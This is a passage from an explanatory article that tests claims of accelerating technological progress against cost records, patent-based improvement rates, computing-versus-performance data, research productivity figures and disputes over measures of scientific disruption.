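The curves describe past data, and Nagy and colleagues warned that they may not predict anything. Koh and Magee published the series in 2006, so the data end at about the time Dennard scaling did. Nagy and colleagues also asked how anyone who allows one change of trend can rule out others. Another change had already begun in the speed of ordinary processors, this time a slowdown in growth.

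## How fast have technologies other than computers improved?

Most other technologies have improved much more slowly than computers. In a widely used collection of cost records, the typical improving technology became about 7% cheaper each year, so its cost halved roughly once a decade. A few technologies became more expensive. A steady 7% annual decline is exponential, but it is much slower than the progress Kurzweil describes.

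### Forecasting a cost from its own past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. They asked how well somebody could have forecast each cost from its past alone. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a constant percentage fall appears as a straight line. Their model is

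y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ (mu), the drift, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% in an average year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the points. This method treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a forecaster expects a technology that has fallen behind to catch up. In a random walk, shocks are permanent. A bad year worsens the starting point for all later years, and forecast uncertainty grows with time even if the forecaster knows the drift, or average rate of change, exactly.

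To forecast τ (tau) years ahead, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last m yearly changes and extended that average from the latest cost. Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up, and any error in the estimated drift counts again for every year ahead. Measured in units of K², the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in estimating the drift. The fraction in front adjusts for K also being an estimate. With five past changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 for one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty. With 33 past changes, the ten-year figure falls to about 14.

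Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting years whose results are already known. They took six consecutive years of a technology's costs, calculated the drift, and forecast each later year up to twenty years ahead. Then they moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts for the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly. They divided each error by that technology's K so that they could pool the errors from technologies as different as milk and memory chips.

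The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a fraction θ (theta) of the previous year's shock to each year's change. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon. They chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, so the average size of the errors doesn't test the model. The way the errors grew over twenty horizons is a better test, because a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit them all.

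### A ten-year forecast for solar modules

A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. A forecast for 2023 then works as follows:

- The median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30 a watt.
- The basic error term is A = τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 = 13.0.
- The link between successive years raises it to A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)A = 32.9.
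- The standard deviation of the log cost is K × √(A*/(1 + θ²)) = 0.15 × √(32.9/1.40) = 0.73.
- A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is a factor of 4.2, so it runs from $0.07 to $1.26.

The median forecast is for the price to fall by nearly two-thirds, but the range includes a 50% rise. Farmer and Lafond's own forecast went to 2030, and they gave a 5% chance that solar modules would then cost at least as much as in 2013.

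The decline continued. Complete utility-scale solar plants cost $0.69 a watt in 2024, 87% less than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported in pv magazine. That price includes modules, inverters and installation, so an entire plant cost less per watt than the modules alone had in 2013, even before adjusting for inflation. For 2024, the model gives a median module price of $0.27 a watt and a range from $0.06 to $1.24. The plant price rules out the upper part of that range but doesn't show whether modules cost more or less than the median.

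Progress has since slowed. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants over their lifetimes was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, up from $43 the year before, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. In IRENA's report on 2025 costs, Dardour and Zamora (2026) write that solar and onshore wind costs "have begun to stabilise" as the technologies mature, and they expect costs to fall more slowly up to 2035. One flat year is weak evidence, because shocks of 15% are ordinary. But a model with constant drift can account for a technology maturing only through a wide margin of error.

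### How fast the 66 technologies improved

Costs fell by a statistically significant amount for 53 of the 66 technologies. The table shows the five whose costs fell fastest and a selection of the others.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 39% | 17 months |
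| DRAM | 0.45 | 36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 0.04 | 4% | 17 years |
| Electric cookers | 0.02 | 2% | 35 years |

Five technologies improved at rates people associate with Moore's law, the slowest being laser diodes at 0.36. The other 48, led by polyester fibre at 0.12, improved at a third of that rate or less. The five fast technologies were also harder to predict, because K rises with the rate of improvement.

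Thirteen technologies showed no significant fall in cost, among them crude oil, petrol, cane sugar, US corn and nuclear power. Corn had the same drift as milk, −0.02, but it fluctuated several times as much from year to year, so 34 years of data were too few to distinguish its trend from zero. The cost of electricity from US nuclear plants doubled or tripled, and for several decades experts' forecasts of it were too low by about a factor of three. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend. Nuclear power refutes Kurzweil's law if the law is meant to cover every technology. If the law is meant only as an average, the relevant figure is the typical rate of improvement in these data, which is 7% a year or less.

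Even that figure may overstate how fast technologies in general improve. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by availability, and researchers are more likely to record the costs of things that are getting cheaper. They also used each technology's complete record to identify the thirteen non-improvers and drop them before running the hindcasts. A forecaster in the past could not have known which costs would keep falling, so the method had an easier test than it would face in real use. On the other hand, measuring only cost understates progress when quality improves. A television that costs the same as its predecessor but has a much better picture counts as no progress.

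The data's main weakness for studying the period since the 1980s is its age. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies that improved, and the chemical series come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they can't show anything about later progress. Milk alone, with a 79-year record, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts, although weighting every technology equally did not change the results much.

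IRENA's figures extend a few of the energy series. From 2010 to 2025 the cost of electricity fell by 72% for concentrating solar plants, which use mirrors to collect heat, and by 71% for onshore wind, or about 8% a year for each, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. In Farmer and Lafond's older data, concentrating solar had improved by about 7% a year and wind turbines by 4%. Geothermal power's costs had fallen by 5% a year for 26 years, one of the steadiest improvements in that collection, but the cost of installing it rose between 2010 and 2022, as PV Tech's *IRENA* reports.

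### Does production predict costs better than time?

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936. Wright's law, the generalisation that later researchers drew from his work, holds that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number ever made. As an equation,

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

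For solar modules ω (omega) is −0.38. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, each doubling of cumulative production has gone with a 23% fall in price.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with a constant yearly drift on 51 of the 53 improving technologies. Wright's law performed only slightly better, even though the test gave it the actual future production figures, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have.

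If cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate r, Wright's law becomes an exponential trend in time with a drift of ω × r, where ω is the Wright's law exponent. For solar modules, ω was −0.380 and r was 0.318, which gives −0.121, the same drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from prices. Cumulative production usually looks like a smooth exponential because even large fluctuations in yearly production have little effect on the running total. When r varies little, researchers can't use the data to separate the effect of making more from the effect of waiting longer.

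The fitted numbers can be very misleading. For milk, ω is a huge −2.6, which, read literally, means that another doubling of all the milk ever produced would make production six times as good. The value is so large because milk's cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year, and ω is a slow rate of improvement divided by that even slower growth.

The difference between the laws matters for policy. If production itself cuts costs, a government can make a technology cheaper by subsidizing early purchases, but if costs fall with time regardless, the subsidy only brings purchases forward. Low prices also increase sales, so causation may run from cost to production. The best evidence would come from cases where production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. A later study by Lafond and others used military production in the Second World War and found that experience and the passage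 of time had contributed about equally to falling costs.

New technologies are also hard to forecast because the result depends on assumptions about how they improve. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, points out that different components can get cheaper through different mechanisms, and that forecasters have to decide whether experience with one design also improves competing designs. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technological trends and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

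### Estimating 1,757 rates from patents

Direct measurements cover only a small part of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to estimate the rest from patents. They began with about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, each with codes from both a US and an international classification. They paired the codes to sort 97% of the patents into 1,757 technological domains, such as electrical connectors or fibre-optic transmission.

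They then measured how central each domain's patents were in the network of citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. In 30 technologies with measured performance, those with more central patents had improved faster, perhaps because they drew more on advances made elsewhere. Apart from a small statistical correction, the fitted equation is

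yearly rate = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is the average centrality of the domain's patents, from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in X multiplies the estimated rate by 1.9.

Estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for client-server network software. The mean is 19.2%, but a few very fast domains pull it up. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and nearly 83% by less than 25%. Among the largest domains, the estimated yearly rates are 7.1% for pharmaceuticals, 8.8% for electric motors, 13.3% for batteries and fuel cells, 14.0% for internal combustion engines and 42.6% for semiconductor devices. The slowest domains include candles, handles, coat hangers and hammocks.

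Some of the individual estimates are hard to believe. At 228.8% a year, client-server software would have become about 150,000 times as good in a decade. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured progress in software, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the evidence behind the equation. Rates ranged from 3% to 65% a year in an earlier set of 28 measured technologies from the same line of research, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). The estimate for engines also looks too high. At 14% a year, they would have improved fiftyfold between 1985 and 2015, but neither the power, the fuel economy nor the price of car engines improved nearly that much.

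The method may also miss fast progress. The domain for detecting, copying and synthesising biological molecules has an estimated rate of 5.6%, the lowest of the fifty largest domains. Yet in the later part of the period the patents cover, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year. The domain is much broader than sequencing, but a reader could not have guessed from its estimated rate that sequencing was improving so quickly.

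The pattern of many slow technologies and a few fast ones is more credible than any single rate. It resembles the distribution in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, but some resemblance was likely because the researchers calibrated their equation using measurements of similar technologies.

### Why these methods can't detect acceleration

Kurzweil claims that the rate of improvement itself rises. Neither collection can test this directly, because both methods assign each technology a single constant rate.

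Farmer and Lafond's drift is the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year for forty years has a drift of −0.10. So does one whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year for twenty years and then by 0.15 a year for the next twenty, although its rate of decline tripled. Singh and colleagues assume constant exponential improvement and calculate one average centrality for all of a domain's patents over four decades, so their method gives a single rate for each domain even if the true rate changed.

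A researcher can find acceleration only by fitting a curve whose rate can change, as Nagy and colleagues did for information technology with their parameter λ. Farmer, who also worked on that study, and Lafond accept that a constant rate may be a fair approximation for no more than about fifty years.

The hindcasts offer an indirect test of whether rates of improvement were generally rising. If they were, actual costs would tend to be lower than forecasts based on past rates. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This is only weak evidence against general acceleration, because few technologies have records long enough for such forecasts and much of the data is old.

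### Jumps at the frontier

A smooth long-run trend can hide very irregular progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the value that the top 1% of each year's products reached. They defined the frontier as the best such value so far, and counted an advance whenever it rose by more than about 26% between one year with data and the next.

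Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement. This is consistent with engineers making a breakthrough and then going years without another.

The figures are weaker evidence of punctuated progress than they seem. A frontier defined as the best value so far can only stay level or rise, and a capability that improved by a steady 20% a year would never register an advance. Rare events also tend to be isolated by chance. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If advances fell at random in 11% of years, about 89% of episodes would last one year, which is more than the 77.8% they observed among the 29. They say that to show punctuated progress, they would need to compare the data with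 models of smooth progress and of rare events, which they did not do.

They also found that, for the median capability, only 1.46% of listed components came within 25% of the frontier. In 179 of the 204 capabilities, the gap between the best products and the typical one widened over time. These figures count product listings rather than sales, so they don't show what people bought. They are still a reason for caution about trends built only from record-holders, like the ones Nagy and colleagues used, since the typical product can lag far behind the best and fall further back.

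M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the next advance from the frontier's own history. Their predictions got worse when they added twenty measures of competition and product variety.

### Sequencing, batteries, aircraft and crops

DNA sequencing is the strongest case outside electronics. Farmer and Lafond's series covers the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome for 13 years from 2001. Over the twelve years between the first and last points, the cost fell at a log rate of 0.84 a year, or more than 20,000-fold in total. Progress was very uneven, with yearly shocks about as large as the average yearly fall. In the US National Human Genome Research Institute's records, on which the series is based, the cost fell about twentyfold between October 2007 and October 2008 alone, as laboratories switched to machines that read many fragments of DNA at once. It later fell from about $5,000 in late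 2013 to about $500 in 2022, halving about every two and a half years. That is still fast, but it is a third of the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, a genome would have cost a few dollars by 2022.

Batteries have improved at a rate closer to that of solar modules. BloombergNEF, a research firm that surveys the industry every year, put the average price of lithium-ion battery packs at $806 per kilowatt-hour in 2013 and $115 in 2024, both in 2024 dollars. The price fell by about 16% a year, a little faster than the 13.3% that Singh and colleagues estimated for their broader domain.

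Aircraft speed has not improved since the 1980s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Ordinary long-distance jets cruise at about 85% of the speed of sound, as the Boeing 747 did in 1970, and the speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. Stine expected his curve of transport speeds to approach infinity in 1982, but airliner speeds had already stopped rising by then. Aircraft did improve in other ways, notably fuel consumption and safety, so the example shows only that one measure can stop growing while engineers continue to work on the technology.

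The trend for spacecraft is less clear. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) plotted how long craft sent to explore other bodies in the solar system had lasted. They found that lifespans doubled every 7 years overall but improved little after the 1990s. Among NASA-led missions since then, lifespans doubled every 17 years. Newcomers' short-lived first attempts may explain part of the slowdown.

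Even the earlier growth is partly an artefact. Berleant and colleagues dated each spacecraft by the year it stopped working, to avoid understating the lifespans of those still running. But a spacecraft that stopped in 1965 can't have lasted more than a few years, because nobody had launched any before the late 1950s. The longest possible lifespan therefore rises with the date, which would produce an upward trend at first even if spacecraft had not become more durable.

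Crop yields have grown steadily but slowly. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farmers harvested an average of 118 bushels of corn an acre in 1985 and 179 in 2024. That is growth of about 1.1% a year, which doubles yields in roughly 65 years. The growth has been closer to linear than exponential. Yields have risen by between one and two bushels an acre a year, and a constant gain becomes a smaller percentage as yields rise.

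### Are microchips the exception?

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who writes about energy and the history of technology, thinks Moore's law has given people a false idea of progress in general. In "Moore's Curse", a 2015 magazine column, he argued that the technologies that produce food and energy and move people and goods improve by only a few per cent a year, about a tenth as fast as microchips.

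Among the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection that improved, the median rate was one-seventh that of transistors, and corn yields and aircraft speed did worse. Singh and colleagues take 36.5% a year as the improvement rate for integrated circuits, and only 201 of their 1,757 technology domains, about 11%, exceed it.

But microchips are one exception among several. Hard disks, which store data magnetically, and DNA sequencing both improved faster than transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data. Most of the 201 fast domains in the patent study are in software and telecommunications. All these fields rely on chips to some extent. A sequencing machine, for example, would be of little use without a computer to assemble the fragments. The evidence better fits a modified version of Smil's argument, in which fast progress has been concentrated in technologies for storing, sending, processing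 and reading information. This agrees with Kurzweil's remark that his law is clearest in information technologies, but counts against extending the law to everything else.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much the parts of a system interact. When they interact little, engineers can improve one part without redesigning the others, and programmers deliberately build software this way. In an engine or an aircraft, nearly every change affects something else. Effort alone doesn't seem to account for the difference, since the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated rates of improvement.

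Solar modules and batteries fit Smil's argument less well, because they belong to the energy sector, one of his main examples of slow progress, yet their costs fell by 10% to 16% a year. That is far below the best rates for chips but several times the rate he considers normal. Over 57 years, solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper. Chips have also become less exceptional by some measures. The speed of an ordinary processor on a single program now grows by about 9% a year, slightly less than the rate at which solar module costs had been falling.

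## Do exponentially growing inputs produce exponentially growing results?

Exponentially growing inputs have usually produced steady rather than accelerating progress. Chess programs gained about the same number of rating points each year while their computing power multiplied, and chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by employing many times more researchers. Whether results count as linear or exponential often depends on the scale used to measure them.

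### Computing power in chess and weather forecasting

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

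The chess analysis covers programs from 1957 to 2019. It measures strength by Elo rating, which ranks players by their results, and computing power by the number of positions a program examined per second. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year while computing power rose by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, so the growth in computing power would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year.

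For weather, they used temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while NOAA's computing power grew by about half each year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop in error of a third of a degree. The fitted lines imply that a five-day forecast needs about 700 times as much computing power to be as accurate as a three-day forecast. At NOAA's rate of growth, that increase takes 16 years, so forecasting one more day ahead with the same accuracy takes about eight years of exponential growth in computing power.

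Go ratings rose by 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess. There is less evidence for protein folding, where the team found figures on computing power for only five models, and for oil exploration, where they had usable drilling records from only one company, BP.

Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, but these percentages don't reliably measure its contribution, because algorithms and data improved over the same years and a regression on computing power alone picks up their effects too. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing out that engineers in these fields test whether more computing helps before they pay for it. This shows that computing matters, but not how much. They also cite a test indicating that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched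 Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue needed to examine 200 million positions a second. Better algorithms had therefore replaced a great deal of computing, even though computing explains 88% of the variation in the chess data.

### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Thompson and colleagues describe the gains as linear, which is true of chess as long as Elo points are the measure. The Elo system defines ratings by odds. If one player is rated d points above another, the odds in the stronger player's favour are

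odds = 10^(d/400)

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Adding a constant number of points therefore multiplies the odds by a constant factor. The table follows a program that gains 40 points a year, close to the historical average, against an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Rating compared with opponent | Odds of winning | Expected share of points |
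|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 30 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The same progress is linear when measured by rating, exponential by odds and S-shaped by points won. The rating actually rose by 37.6 points a year, so the odds grew by 24% a year and doubled about every three years. Computing power grew faster, by 38% a year.

Changing the scale on which results are measured can make any steadily rising curve straight or exponential. A claim that results grew linearly or exponentially therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale, for instance that it measures the money a better forecast saves or the years of life a drug adds. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so a claim that one program's rating is 12% higher than another's is meaningless.

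The same problem affects a well-known argument by the AI researcher François Chollet. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science advances linearly although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He wrote that people did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while knowledge of algorithms had become only a few times broader. These are impressions, and there is no unit of understanding for checking a claim like "50 times better". Chollet later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data. They had asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and choose the more important one in each pair, and found little improvement from decade to decade. This is better evidence than impressions, but such comparisons rank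 discoveries without showing how many times more important one is than another.

Chollet also offered a mathematical model in which a field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries possible with that effort. In his simulation the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that impact falls exponentially, so exponential growth in resources produces only linear progress.

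His numbers don't fit that conclusion. In an exponential decline each figure would be the same fraction of the one before, but the second is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. They fit square-root growth in total impact much better. If researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, total impact after k researchers is about 816 × √k, so the first three contribute about 816, 338 and 260. The formula holds until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the field's possible impact. Up to that point, exponential growth in the number of researchers produces exponential growth in total impact, at half the rate.

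The correction also changes Chollet's conclusion about AI. He argued that the progress of a self-improving AI would shrink towards zero unless the AI received ever more computing power. But if the AI's research speed is proportional to what it has already discovered, the square-root rule gives steady linear progress, still far from an intelligence explosion, until discoveries in the field begin to run out.

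### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have measured the effort behind exponential trends more carefully. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. If research productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

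"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. It treats the doubling of transistors every two years as constant from 1971 to 2014, and adds up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to it, a fall in research productivity of 6.8% a year. Depending on which spending is counted, the fall ranges from 8-fold, using only the share that matches a firm's semiconductor patents, to 26-fold, using a broad definition.

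Steady exponential growth can thus coexist with falling research productivity, provided that the number of researchers also grows exponentially. One way to see this is to suppose that each advance makes the next one harder:

A′/A = aS/A^β

Here A is the number of transistors per chip, A′ is its rate of increase, S is the number of researchers, a is a constant and β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder. A grows at a constant percentage rate when S rises in proportion to A^β. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times, a 3-million-fold increase, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which gives a β of about 0.19. The equation implies that if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen only about 1,100-fold by 2014, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight.

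Research productivity has also fallen outside chipmaking. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms that Bloom and colleagues examined. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up study that used the same method outside the United States and got similar results.

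The finding depends on the scale of measurement as much as the chess ratings do. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as the normal case. On their figures, the doubling that began in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors to a chip as the one that began in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. Transistors added per researcher therefore rose more than 160,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues accept that they chose their definition for convenience, and suggest that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for testing Kurzweil's law, which predicts that growing investment should raise the growth rate, whereas the 18-fold increase in research effort did not shorten the doubling time.

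### New drugs per research dollar

In drug development, growing effort has not produced exponentially growing results. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had fallen roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. They called this trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

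Many of the inputs improved at rates closer to Moore's law over the same period. DNA sequencing, the automated testing of chemical compounds and computer-aided drug design all became orders of magnitude cheaper or faster. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell attributes the contrast partly to the industry's past success. When a patent expires, a good drug becomes cheap but works as well as before, so any new drug for the same disease has to beat it. Over 90% of US prescriptions are now for such generic drugs. Research therefore moves to diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory and animal tests are bad at predicting what will help patients, so testing a hundred times as many compounds can still produce few useful drugs.

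The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals had run at 20 to 30 a year and have since roughly doubled, with 46 in 2025. *The endless frontier?*, a study of more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017, found that fewer projects were failing at every stage of clinical research. Part of the recovery comes from targeting rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which laboratory models are more predictive. As a result, the average new drug has fewer potential patients. But Deloitte estimates that the average cost of taking a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, although some of that increase is inflation. It puts the return on research investment at 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without the new class of weight-loss and diabetes drugs.

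### Innovations per person and disruptive papers

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, claimed in 2005 that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took about 7,200 important developments from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to about seven developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. He expected the rate to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

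Kurzweil replied that the list of events was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. John Smart, another futurist, argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. Historians also need time to recognise which recent developments were important, which lowers the latest figures. A more serious problem for Huebner's conclusion is that the total number of developments a year rose more than tenfold. Seven a year per billion people meant about 4 in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. If his data are sound, they show a fall in innovation per person, not a fall in total innovation.

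A newer dispute concerns how far research papers break with earlier work. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers had become much less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, and patents between 1980 and 2010. They used an index based on later citations:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is 0.4. The idea is that a disruptive paper leads later researchers to disregard the work it built on. In the social sciences, the average score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010.

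A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that a software bug had hidden about 970,000 papers with perfect scores from the published charts. In Holst and colleagues' own database, most perfect scores belonged to papers with no recorded references. When they looked up 100 of those papers, 93 had references that the database had missed. Such errors were more common for older papers. Without the perfect scores, the decline in disruptiveness almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

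Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was much worse than theirs. It included editorials, obituaries and Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in the database that Park and colleagues had used, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' own correction, the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That is a real decline on this index, but only about a sixth of the fall of 0.48 first reported for the social sciences.

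*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. In their title, the critics now said only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, and their university, VUB, said that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, counted more than 100 studies that had found declining disruptiveness. But many of them use the same index or a similar one, so they share its faults. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) showed that the index falls as the volume of research grows. One reason is that papers now have longer reference lists, which makes a later paper more likely to cite at least one of the same works.

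The index may not identify disruptive work. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested it and seven variants on 10.7 million papers, measuring how often a paper honoured by a major prize or list scored higher than a random other paper. With the original index, the honoured paper scored higher 47% of the time on average across five groups of honoured papers, slightly worse than chance, compared with 95% for a plain citation count. The test is imperfect because prizes reward importance as well as disruption, but a measure that performs this badly can't show whether science is slowing down.

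The number of breakthroughs could also have stayed constant or risen while the average fell, because the number of papers and patents has grown so much. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, particularly in information technology.

### The complexity brake

In their 2011 article "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves used the idea of diminishing returns to argue against Kurzweil. They said software would have to improve as dramatically as hardware, which would require a deep understanding of human thought. What they called a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution shaped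 each part of the brain for its own purpose, so researchers can't learn how the rest works by studying one part, as they could with a memory chip.

Kurzweil answered the same month. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 and took one minute in 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be more complicated than the genome that specifies it, which holds about 800 million bytes, or perhaps 50 million after compression, so the brain's trillions of connections must come largely from repeating a few patterns.

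The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve as fast as chips, though one example can't show that they usually do. The genome argument is weaker, because a short description can be very hard to work out. Allen and Greaves were right that progress tends to get harder, as falling research productivity in chips and crops confirms. But both sides overestimated how much AI would depend on brain science. AI has since advanced mainly through training neural networks on large amounts of data, without a detailed account of how people think.

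Falling research productivity also doesn't rule out a singularity, because its effect depends on who does the research. Suppose that machines replace human researchers in the equation for transistors and that research effort S rises in proportion to A. Then A′ is proportional to A^(2 − β), and growth is hyperbolic if β is below 1. With the β of 0.19 from Moore's law, A would approach infinity at a finite date. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year while total factor productivity has grown by less than 2%, so β is around 3, and growth would slow even if machines did the research.

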